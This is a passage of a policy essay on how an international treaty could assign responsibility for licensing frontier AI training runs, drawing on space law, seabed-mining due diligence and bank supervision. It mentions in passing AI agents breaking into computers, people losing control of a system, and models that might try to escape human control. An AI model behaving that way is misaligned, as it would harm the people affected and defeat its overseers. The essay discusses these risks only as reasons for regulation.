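A developer could also divide a training run between countries. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange results after every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, using up to 112 H100s at a time. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it isn't proof the method would work at the frontier.

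If it does, counting operations separately at each site could miss a large training run. A developer could reach the 10²⁶ threshold by performing 10²⁵ operations in each of ten countries, and each host would see only a tenth of the total. The treaty would have to count all the operations that go into a model, wherever they take place. The November rule similarly adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a unified whole.

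No host state could do this sum alone, so one state would need to receive the figures from all the sites. With this kind of training, each site also holds a complete copy of the model, so a theft in the least secure country would be as serious as one at the developer's headquarters.

Training a model in stages causes a similar problem. A company might pretrain a model in Malaysia and then improve it with reinforcement learning in China. If the treaty treated these as separate runs, each might fall below the threshold, even though both produced the finished model.

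### When the weights move

After training, a developer can easily move the model abroad. A model of K3's size, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, would take up 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection between data centres could send it to another country in about forty minutes. The host state could then still inspect the computers that trained the model, but it could no longer stop anyone from using it.

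A satellite's launching state stays the same even if the operator later sells the satellite to a foreign company. That may be tolerable for liability, but it makes little sense to have Thailand supervise a model that now runs only in China. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement has a better rule, under which responsibility for exported nuclear material passes to the receiving state when that state accepts it, and no later than when it arrives. An AI treaty could likewise let a developer move weights only to a state that had agreed to supervise their use.

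But shipping uranium removes it from the exporting country, whereas sending a file leaves the original in place. The first state would have to remain responsible until it had confirmed that the developer had deleted every copy, and it is very hard to prove that nobody has kept one. If the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, no single receiving state could take over responsibility.

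American law has recently moved away from general controls on model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for them but was never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolishes this category and tightens controls on chips. Officials can still restrict particular models, as they did with Anthropic's in June.

### Data centres in orbit

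Some companies want to put data centres in space, where sunlight is plentiful and the centres need no land or grid connection. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, on which it trained a tiny language model. Google announced plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre.

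None of this is close to frontier training yet. On the earlier assumptions, a single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if orbital data centres grow large enough, the difference between territory and the commons will disappear, because there will be no host government to inspect the site. The operator's state would then have to supervise it directly under Article VI.

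The duty would nevertheless have very little to do with AI safety. Satellite licences cover matters such as radio interference, collisions and disposal, and the Outer Space Treaty has no standard for what a satellite's chips may compute. A company could have a valid licence for its data centre in orbit without any regulator having asked about the model. It is also unclear which state would be responsible for a customer. If Moonshot, working from an office in Beijing, rented chips on an American satellite, the United States would have to supervise the satellite's operator, but Moonshot's training run might or might not count as a Chinese "national activity in outer space".

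An AI treaty should therefore apply explicitly to orbital data centres and treat the state of registry as the host state. The rest of the rule could stay the same as for data centres on the ground.

### A workable allocation

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg and subsidiaries there and in the Cayman Islands, but managers ran much of its business from London. No supervisor oversaw the whole bank, which helped it conceal an enormous fraud until regulators closed it in 1991. The Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, then agreed that one home supervisor should oversee each international bank as a whole. Other countries could restrict or exclude a bank whose home supervisor wasn't capable of doing this.

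An AI treaty could adopt the same division between a lead state and host states:

Under the proposed treaty, the lead state is the one where the developer, or the company that ultimately controls it, has its headquarters. It must authorize and supervise the whole training run, wherever the computers are. A host state must not let a data centre on its territory contribute to a run above the agreed threshold without proof of the lead state's authorization. The host state must also be able to stop the run, and must give the lead state the information it needs. Each party must require cloud providers to identify large customers and their ultimate owners, record the compute they use, and stop work on a lawful order. If the lead state has not joined the treaty, the host state must take over its duties or refuse the run. A developer may move the model's weights only to a state that has accepted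 responsibility for supervising their use.

In the imagined version of the Moonshot case, China would license the run and track its total operations. The Thai data centre would check the licence before supplying the chips, a check nobody made for Swarm's satellites. If Moonshot later added a site in Europe, that host would also report to China. If China stayed outside the treaty, Thailand would have to evaluate the model itself or turn Moonshot away.

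Thailand might find it hard to judge whether a frontier model is safe, because very few countries have officials who can. Most hosts would therefore rely on the lead state's licence or refuse the customer. They could share a team of experts, but a host that wanted the business would still be tempted to accept a poor licence.

A company can also move its headquarters, as the Chinese-founded AI startup Manus did when it moved to Singapore in 2025, and a developer might do so to get a more lenient lead state. The treaty could keep the old lead state responsible until the new one had reviewed and accepted the company. It would still have to settle cases like Google DeepMind, where the clause would make the United States the lead state and Britain might well object. The two governments could agree to share the work or transfer the lead, as long as they told the other parties which of them was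 in charge.

Cloud providers would be a weak point because they often can't tell who is behind a customer. The servers in the disputed Qingyang documents belonged to a company whose website calls it a drone distributor, and it had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. A developer could also rent from several providers through different shell companies and keep each contract below the reporting threshold. To catch this, states would have to compare records across borders, and companies would have to give up a good deal of commercial privacy.

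Politics might be a greater obstacle. Thailand could fulfil its duty under the clause by accepting a Chinese licence, but American export law might still bar the data centre from serving the company. The United States would be unlikely to give up that power just because China had promised to supervise Moonshot. If it didn't, China might see little reason to let foreign officials collect information about its developers.

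The allocation would also fail if neither the company's home state nor the host state joined the treaty. The parties could refuse to sell advanced chips to such countries, but that would work only while the parties made the chips that frontier developers needed.

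## Would states accept the rule and apply it strictly?

A treaty could name a responsible state for every developer and still achieve nothing if the main AI powers refused to join, or if they joined and then licensed whatever their companies proposed. Space law gives some reason to hope they would join, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on state responsibility for private companies during the Cold War, after starting from opposite positions.

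### The bargain behind Article VI

In 1962 the Soviet Union wanted to keep companies out of space. Its draft declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962), reserved space activities "solely and exclusively" to states. Another clause condemned spy satellites. The United States preferred to begin with narrower agreements on rescuing astronauts and paying for accidents, and the session ended without agreement on any proposal.

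The dispute was partly commercial. A Reuter report from that year, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, listed a Soviet demand that governments own and operate all communications satellites. American telephone interests were already running one, Telstar, in cooperation with their government. Congress soon authorized a private Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). Dula (1979) writes that chartering it made the Soviet effort moot.

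Their compromise, under which states would answer for companies, first appeared in a General Assembly declaration in December 1963. According to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967), the Soviet Union copied it into its draft treaty in 1966, and the American delegate readily accepted it.

He had little reason to object. Dembling and Arons' obvious example of a company the rule would cover was Comsat, which federal agencies already authorized and regulated, so the United States was promising to do something it already did. The two lawyers also saw that the rule would still forbid unregulated private activity once private spaceflight became commonplace. The rule was decades old by the time companies like SpaceX existed and could object to it.

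It is less clear how much the Americans thought they had promised. Bin Cheng, the jurist behind the prevailing reading of Article VI, called the article "almost revolutionary" because it made states directly responsible for their companies' activities. But *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) relays Schmeichel's point that Dembling, who took part in the negotiations, never made so strong a claim. Nelson suggests in Völkerrechtsblog that the drafters may have left "national activities" vague on purpose, so that both superpowers could sign the text and read it differently.

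Military questions were harder. The United States and the Soviet Union already had military satellites, so the treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, but not spy satellites. The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) describes how the parties regulated what they could agree on and left out the rest.

### How much of this holds for AI?

Two rivals lead AI development, as they once led space exploration, but this time neither wants to reserve the field to the state. China has private developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so an AI treaty could start from the compromise that the space negotiators reached. The Soviet Union gave up its demand for a ban on private space activity in return for a government it could hold responsible, but neither the United States nor China has a similar demand to trade away. Each would need another reason to accept limits,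 most plausibly an assurance that the other's developers faced the same ones.

States also agreed to the rule before there was much of a space industry to resist it, which is no longer possible for AI. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022. Accepting the rule would also require the two governments to give up much more than it did in 1967, because frontier training is the activity in which they most want to win. In that respect, it is more like the military satellites that the space negotiators left alone than like Comsat.

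Verity Harding's *Lessons from history* (2020) makes the case for optimism. Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, points out that states signed the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War, only two decades after the Second World War. Quartz quotes her as calling that period "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She thinks keeping the treaty short was wise because it put a basic framework in place before anyone landed on the Moon. More recently, in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she called talk of an AI arms race between America and China "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and said the space race was a better comparison.

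Harding developed the argument in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, which credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against international cooperation. The book describes AI, like space in the 1960s, as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who reviewed it, thinks this is an exaggeration because neither field was ever a blank sheet. He also finds space an odd example of public control, because Elon Musk dominates the American space programme and is a leading figure in AI. Harding's account depends on exceptional leadership by those three presidents, and she concedes that the political will is now missing.

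The objection about Musk matters less for Article VI than for Harding's wider hope that citizens will shape technology. SpaceX still needs a licence to launch, and the United States is still responsible for it. The lack of political will is a more serious problem. Harding's example shows that hostility alone does not prevent an agreement, but the rule the rivals agreed on in 1967 hardly restricted what either was doing.

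Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a different objection. He told Quartz that businesses already use AI widely, unlike rockets in the 1960s, and that a short treaty would go out of date without a body that could adjust its rules. This is a particular problem for a licensing treaty because its compute thresholds would need repeated revision.

### Convenient sponsors

States might be lenient for two reasons. A small state might offer an easy licence to attract a company that would otherwise go elsewhere. A major power might relax the rules for its own companies to keep them ahead of a rival's. Other countries can refuse to recognise a small state's licence without much harm to themselves, but they would find it much harder to refuse one issued by the United States or China.

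The Metals Company has sought to mine the seabed through both small states and a large one. Nauru and Tonga sponsored its subsidiaries before the International Seabed Authority. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, and the Authority missed the deadline. In April 2025 the United States revived a 1980 statute for licensing seabed mining, and the company's American subsidiary applied under it, outside the treaty. UiT describes such corporate groups as engaged in "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing the country whose rules suit them best. The company's move to the United States shows that a single standard for all sponsors, the seabed regime's answer to convenient licences, cannot stop a company from turning to a powerful state that never joined the treaty. The move is not evidence that Nauru's or Tonga's laws were lax, and the company attributes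 it to the Authority's delay.

### Are major powers relaxing their rules to stay ahead?

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

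The postponement has several explanations besides competition with America and China. The European Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper that predates the postponement, attributes the EU's wider retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth.

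The postponed duties also fit poorly with a race for the frontier, because they fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes. The separate duties on developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025. A government that wanted to get ahead in frontier AI would presumably have relaxed those, and Europe has few frontier developers to favour anyway. The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that generate fake nude images of people without their consent.

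Rivalry more plausibly explains why the United States relies on voluntary testing and commitments, because officials cite it themselves. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Wilkinson and colleagues note that opponents of a slowdown often cite competition with China. Trump has also tried to stop individual US states from regulating AI.

Still, the reason officials give may not be the real one. Companies that want lighter rules have an interest in mentioning China, and an administration that dislikes regulation might well have avoided licensing even without a foreign rival. The administration has not always been lenient either, as its export order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

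The cause of leniency affects what a treaty could achieve. If Washington is lenient mainly because it fears that Beijing will be, a treaty binding both could remove that reason. If the main cause is lobbying or a general dislike of regulation, officials could sign the treaty and keep approving everything.

### When does leniency pay?

Rivalry could make two governments lenient even if both would prefer strict rules. Suppose each of two states can license its developers strictly or leniently. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each state thinks it does, counting both safety and its technological position.

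| | State B is strict | State B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A is lenient** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by being lenient whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if B is lenient. The same is true for B, so both are lenient and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been strict.

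Now suppose the treaty penalizes any lenient state, for example by restricting its access to other members' markets. Without the penalty, A gets 1 more from leniency than from strictness whatever B does, so any penalty above 1 would make strictness the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, A would get 3 from strictness and 2.5 from leniency if B is strict, or 1 from strictness and 0.5 from leniency if B is lenient.

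The penalty must be larger if leniency is hard to detect. If the other parties notice leniency only half the time, the expected penalty is only half the full one, so the full penalty must exceed 2. If only strict states would punish lenient ones, two lenient states would not punish each other, and neither could gain by becoming strict on its own. An outside body or a larger group of members might prevent this.

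Repeating the choice can sometimes deter leniency, as a penalty would. Suppose the two states choose every year, and each will be lenient for good once the other has been. A state that is lenient first gets 4 instead of 3 that year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it values each year at least half as much as the year before, the later losses at least equal the first year's gain, and it has no reason to be lenient.

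But this reasoning fails if a government believes a short lead in AI could be decisive, because it would then care little about the later years. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* asks whether AI has a "finish line" or progress is more of a continuum. If governments came to see it as a continuum, they would expect to gain less from a year of leniency.

The example also leaves out the harm a lenient state might do to itself. An accident with an American model could easily hurt Americans first. If a government counted this risk as a loss of more than 1 in the example, it would be strict without any treaty. It might be strict even while its rival was lenient, though it would still have good reason to want the rival to change.

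### What ties developers to a place?

Small states can profit from leniency only if developers are willing to move there. Frontier training, unlike an office, is hard to move because it needs advanced chips, which American export rules may keep out of the new country, and enough electricity to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. Construction would take longer in a country without spare power or grid connections.

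Staff are also hard to move, since experienced AI researchers are concentrated in a few cities and many would rather change employers than countries. Customers may matter even more. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, then added privacy information and age checks and restored the service within a month. OpenAI did not depend on Italy for chips or engineers, so it evidently changed its product to keep its Italian users.

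UiT found that seabed miners applying to the United States still rely heavily on partners from countries inside the treaty. One applicant, American Deep Sea Minerals, listed four suitable ships, all registered in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands or New Zealand. Those countries could forbid their ships to take part.

These ties are weaker when a developer can rent computers in one country and keep its headquarters in another, as many Chinese companies do. A lenient state can then host the headquarters without having the power stations to run the developer's computers.

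Some governments also want stricter rules, despite the competition. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, passed its frontier law in 2025, and neither company moved its headquarters out of the state. New York, Illinois and the EU also have binding rules. But apart from California, the governments that most want binding rules tend not to be home to the leading developers. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many middle powers have become less interested in strict governance because they worry about losing access to frontier technology. Britain's government, for example, promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

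### Leaving the treaty

A government that joined could later withdraw. The Outer Space Treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea both let a member leave with a year's notice. Arms control treaties usually require the departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but in practice the state decides for itself whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

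Finke considers how withdrawal should work in an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute used in training. He proposes that the agreement run for five years while a new organization works out when members can safely relax the cap. Before then, a member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest data centre construction so far. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to match the leading members and began building, the members would want to be free to respond before the data centre was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, but he also thinks states that cannot lawfully withdraw are more likely to break the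 agreement.

Four months' notice of withdrawal might be too short for a treaty meant to stop major powers from relaxing their rules. A government could build data centres and buy chips while still a member, then give notice and start an unlicensed training run as soon as it left. Finke recognises a similar problem with a fixed expiry date, since developers could spend the last months preparing. A year's notice would give other members more time to react, but it would also keep them bound for longer if the threat came from outside the treaty.

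Withdrawal also weakens the penalty in the two-state example. A lenient state that could avoid a penalty of 1.5 by leaving would have no reason to stay and accept it. For the penalty to work, the remaining members would have to treat a state that left at least as severely as one that stayed and broke the rules.

### Would it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding global rules are nearly impossible at present. The United States has little reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. They argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection applies more to international inspection than to licensing by a state's own officials. A treaty without such inspection might therefore be easier for China to sign, but it would give other countries much less reason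 to trust Chinese licences.

They expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great for governments to ignore, perhaps after an AI failure freezes financial markets or people lose control of a system. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. They do not welcome a crisis, and they say past crises have not reliably produced good rules. They advise governments to draft treaty texts in advance, give safety institutes formal powers to respond, and set up channels for talking to rivals.

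Even the space bargain fits this view fairly well. Between the failed session of 1962 and the declaration of 1963, the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Finke recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war at one in three or higher. This timing makes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a less convincing example of rivals agreeing through foresight alone, though it doesn't prove that the crisis produced the compromise.

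A crisis can also fail to bring rivals together. Chesterman recounts that plans for international control of nuclear weapons failed even soon after Hiroshima. He observes that AI has so far provided no evidence of harm as visceral as that, and the accidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 were far smaller. If an AI disaster looked like an attack by another country, governments might become more determined to get ahead in AI.

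The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, another of Wilkinson and colleagues' examples, led to some agreement quickly. By September, states had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. It drew on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants took until 1994. It requires each state to license its own plants and submit reports for other members to review, but it gives no international body the power to inspect them.

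## Could one standard of due diligence bind every state?

If a treaty told states only to license their frontier developers, one government could test a model for months, another could grant a license without any review, and both would claim to have complied. A similar problem arose over the seabed in 2010. Nauru had agreed to sponsor NORI but worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. At Nauru's prompting, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an eleven-judge panel of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), what a sponsoring state has to do.

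The Chamber's answer, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding. But later courts have quoted it repeatedly, and it is the most detailed account any court has given of how a state should supervise a private company under a treaty.

### What the 2011 opinion requires

The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means", "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost" to make its company follow the rules. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct rather than of result. The judges thought it unreasonable to blame a state for every violation by a company, but also unsatisfactory to excuse the state simply because the company was private.

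Due diligence requires a state to pass laws and to be vigilant in enforcing them and monitoring operators. For this, the Chamber relied on a 2010 judgment of the International Court of Justice about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

How much effort a state must make depends on the risk. The Chamber thought that prospecting for minerals was generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than mining, so a state has to be stricter at each stage. For AI, a state would similarly supervise a model with internet access more strictly than one in a sealed test, and be stricter still before a developer publishes the weights.

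The standard also rises as knowledge improves. The Authority's rules of 2000 on nodules required companies to use the best technology available to them. Its 2010 rules on sulphides, the metal deposits around hot springs on the seabed, required "best environmental practices". The Chamber concluded that states had come to see the higher standard as necessary, and it interpreted the older rules to require it too. An AI regulator under the same duty couldn't defend using a weak test in 2027 because everyone had used it in 2025.

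A state also cannot wait for proof of harm. It breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Chamber treated this precautionary approach as an integral part of due diligence.

Besides supervising the company, the sponsoring state has several duties of its own, which the Chamber called direct obligations. It must help the Authority, take precautions and apply best environmental practices. It must also make sure that the company assesses the environmental impact of its plans and can comply promptly with an emergency order, and that victims of pollution can seek compensation in the state's courts. A state that breaks one of these obligations can't excuse itself by showing that it had good laws for supervising the company.

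The Chamber also ruled that a state can't meet these obligations through a private agreement with the company, because the convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures, and because outsiders couldn't enforce such an agreement against the state and might never see it. The White House accord of September 2026 and the confidential testing framework under the June executive order would both fail for these reasons.

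### The same rule for rich and poor states

Nauru had hoped that developing states might face a lighter duty, but the Chamber decided that the general rules on responsibility apply equally to all sponsors. The convention favours developing states in several specific ways. For example, half of the area that applicants propose to mine is reserved for them and the Authority. But it does not lighten their duty to supervise.

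The judges also reasoned that if poor states could supervise less, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there to get lighter regulation. The Chamber called such states sponsors "of convenience", after the flags of convenience that shipowners use to avoid strict rules at home.

It left a little room for differences between states. The precautionary approach comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states apply it "according to their capabilities", so a developed state may have to take more precautions than a developing one. The duty to follow best environmental practices has no such allowance. Capability means the scientific knowledge and technical skill a state has in the relevant field, which is not the same as wealth.

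That definition would give odd results for AI. Britain has a large government institute that tests models, while some richer countries have nobody who could test them. If the standard depended only on a state's expertise, a wealthy government could keep its duty light by never hiring experts.

Critics usually object that the equal rule shuts out states with little capacity. Nauru has about 12,000 people. To supervise NORI properly, Nauru's officials have to judge studies of a deep-sea ecosystem that specialists barely understand. Such a country can stay out of the industry or rely on scientists the company pays, but if it relies on them, the standard is not equal in practice. The Chamber said that developing states should receive the assistance they need, including training, but training takes years.

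The same objection has some force for AI. If only the United States, China, Britain and a few others can meet the standard, a treaty would help keep frontier development where it already is. But a lower standard for everyone else would be worse, since a model approved by a weak regulator could harm people anywhere. It would be better to let a small country hire another state's testing institute, or share one with its neighbours, while remaining answerable for the decision. Judging by METR's study of Anthropic, the cost need not be prohibitive, though competent and independent evaluators are scarce.

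### What the climate opinions add

Two later opinions made the duty more demanding. In a case about greenhouse gases and the oceans, brought by a group of small island states, ITLOS (2024) held that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. A state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. The tribunal thought this duty particularly relevant where private companies carry out most of the activity, as they do in frontier AI.

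The tribunal also explained that risk depends on both the probability of harm and its severity. Including severity matters for AI because many people who worry about catastrophic AI accidents think they are unlikely.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice reached similar conclusions under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The court applied the duty to prevent environmental harm to the climate as a whole, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, such as smoke drifting over a border.

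Several of the court's other points would be useful in an AI treaty. A state must seek the scientific information it needs to assess a risk, which makes it harder for a rich government to avoid its duty by choosing to stay ignorant. If readily available technology can deal with a risk, the court expects states to use it. They should assess risks in advance and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. Non-binding standards can also help determine what diligence requires, so a technical guideline may matter in court even if no state has ratified it.

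Both courts made more allowance for differences in states' capabilities than the Chamber did in 2011. The International Court of Justice said that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it might not be in breach for failing to prevent harm. But ITLOS warned that states must not use limited means as an excuse for undue delay, and held that even a poor state must do whatever it can.

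These positions can be reconciled, although none of the judges put it this way. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate rule has to cover governments that can do very little. No country has to sponsor a mining company, and a country that can't supervise one can refuse. Licensing a frontier developer or hosting a very large training run is voluntary in the same sense. An AI treaty could therefore hold every state that chooses to do either to the same standard, and consider a state's capability only for duties that fall on all states, such as passing on a warning about a dangerous model in use on their territory.

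The climate opinions are less helpful on what "stringent" means in practice. Commentators have complained that the law of the sea tribunal never explained the term. A court can at least judge a government's climate policy against the agreed goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but AI has no comparable goal.

### Do states already owe this duty for AI?

Some lawyers think general international law already obliges states to supervise AI developers diligently. If they are right, a treaty would only have to fill in the details, and a state that refused to sign would still have the basic duty. An article in Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has held that the rules on the use of force apply to all weapons, whatever technology they use. Another article in Just Security concludes only that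 international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most ambitious argument, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but think it is generally agreed that the probability is not zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

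Their legal argument starts with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay might have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that it now covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones. They then turn to the right to life, which under human rights law requires a state to take positive steps to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. If precaution governs how a state carries out that duty, the state can't wait for proof that AI is dangerous, so it must regulate now.

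Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. Such warnings are legally useful because a state's duty often depends on what it knew or should have known. A government would struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable when the heads of its own leading companies have repeatedly described it in public.

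The argument from precaution faces serious objections. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In 2011 the Chamber, though sympathetic, saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. The Rio Declaration's version is also narrower than the one Druzin and colleagues need, since it concerns environmental degradation and calls only for cost-effective measures. It is reasonable to argue that the principle should cover human extinction because extinction is at least as bad as environmental degradation, but a state that wanted to avoid the duty would object that this is an argument about what the law should be.

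The main difficulty with relying on the right to life is deciding how specific a danger must be before a state has to act. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2004 that Turkey had violated their right to life, relying heavily on an expert report that had warned officials of this danger two years before the explosion. Experts have issued many warnings about AI, but few are as specific as that report.

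Human rights treaties also bind the two leading AI powers unevenly. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it but has long denied that it applies outside American territory, where many victims of an American model might be.

Finally, states have not agreed on how much risk is too much. The International Court of Justice set a stringent standard for the climate partly because the risk was "indisputably established", and it could cite decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The risk of extinction from AI is not indisputably established. Some duty remains, because both law of the sea opinions require precaution when the evidence is incomplete, but the uncertainty makes it harder to argue that existing law requires anything as strict as a licence.

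The case is stronger for less extreme harms that have already happened, such as an AI agent breaking into computers. The *Corfu Channel* rule that a state must not knowingly let others misuse its territory could apply here, but states disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it does, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule.

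States probably already have a duty of due diligence, but a limited one. A government that knew a developer was about to endanger people abroad and did nothing would be in a weak legal position. But a government that has never inspected a developer can still argue that no rule required it to, and only a treaty would settle whether one does.

### A minimum standard

The table lists what such a treaty could require of every state that licenses a frontier developer. It covers models above the agreed threshold and adapts the main elements of the 2011 opinion.

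| | What every state must do | An example of a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Pass a public statute that forbids the listed steps without permission and names an agency that can refuse it | The government relies on voluntary commitments |
| **Licence** | Give written reasons for each approval, and impose conditions that become stricter as the risk grows | A model goes ahead because the agency missed a deadline |
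| **Testing** | Have testers whom the developer can't dismiss examine the model for agreed dangers, under safe conditions | The agency reads only the developer's summary |
| **Monitoring** | Inspect sites and records for as long as the developer keeps the model, and review the rules at least once a year | Nobody visits after granting the licence |
| **Incident reporting** | Make developers report serious incidents within days, and warn any other state whose people are at risk | The agency learns of an incident from the press |
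| **Enforcement** | Be able to stop a run or withdraw a model at once, and penalise violations in practice | The agency finds repeated violations and does nothing |

Every state, whatever its size, would have to meet this standard, though states could set stricter rules, as sponsoring states can under seabed law. A state that borrowed another's testers would still have to read the results and make the decision itself.

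The treaty should also require each state to have the statute in force before it grants its first licence. In 2011 the Chamber held that a sponsoring state needs suitable laws to meet its duty of diligence, but that a company can sign a contract with the Authority before those laws exist. UiT reports that, more than thirty years after the convention entered into force, most parties have not begun to put their obligation to ensure compliance into domestic law. Some may never have expected to need such a law. Parties to an AI treaty could agree not to recognise a licence from a state that lacks the statute.

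Under seabed law, a company must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly, and if it doesn't, the sponsoring state has to step in. The standard for AI could similarly require a developer to show, in a drill before training begins, that it can shut down a run or cut off a model within a set time. An official could check this by timing the drill, and few other parts of the standard would be as easy to measure.

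### What counts as good practice?

Most of the rows in the table depend on a judgment about quality, because an agency could test a model badly and still meet a requirement to test it. The 2011 opinion has the same weakness. The Chamber held that companies must assess their environmental impact, but noted that general international law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. On the seabed, the Authority's technical recommendations fill some of that gap, but critics of its draft mining rules complain that the rules don't define how much environmental harm is acceptable and that companies could treat the assessment as a formality.

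*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that the companies that provide AI systems, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring those systems. If due diligence meant following best practice as the industry defined it, the leading developers would in effect be writing their own licence conditions. Competition could also lower the standard. If they all cut their testing from six weeks to two, two weeks would become normal, and a state that accepted it could claim to be diligent.

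In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a storm in 1928. Without working radios, the crews had missed weather reports that would have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an industry's customs don't settle what care it should take, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea to states when it said that they should use readily available technology. An AI treaty should adopt this rule expressly, so that a state can't defend a bad practice just because every developer follows it.

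The European Union's 2025 code of practice, which accompanies the AI Act, is the nearest thing to a written standard for frontier developers. It covers risk assessment, security and incident reports, with a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Developers helped to shape it, along with academics and civil society groups. It could be a starting point for a treaty, but US officials have criticised European regulation of American companies, and China had no part in writing the code.

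A code is also limited by the state of the science. The outside audits that Martin and Kelly have in mind are plausible for security, access controls and records, where auditors in other industries have decades of experience. They are much less plausible for judging whether a model would try to escape human control, because there is still no agreed way to measure that.

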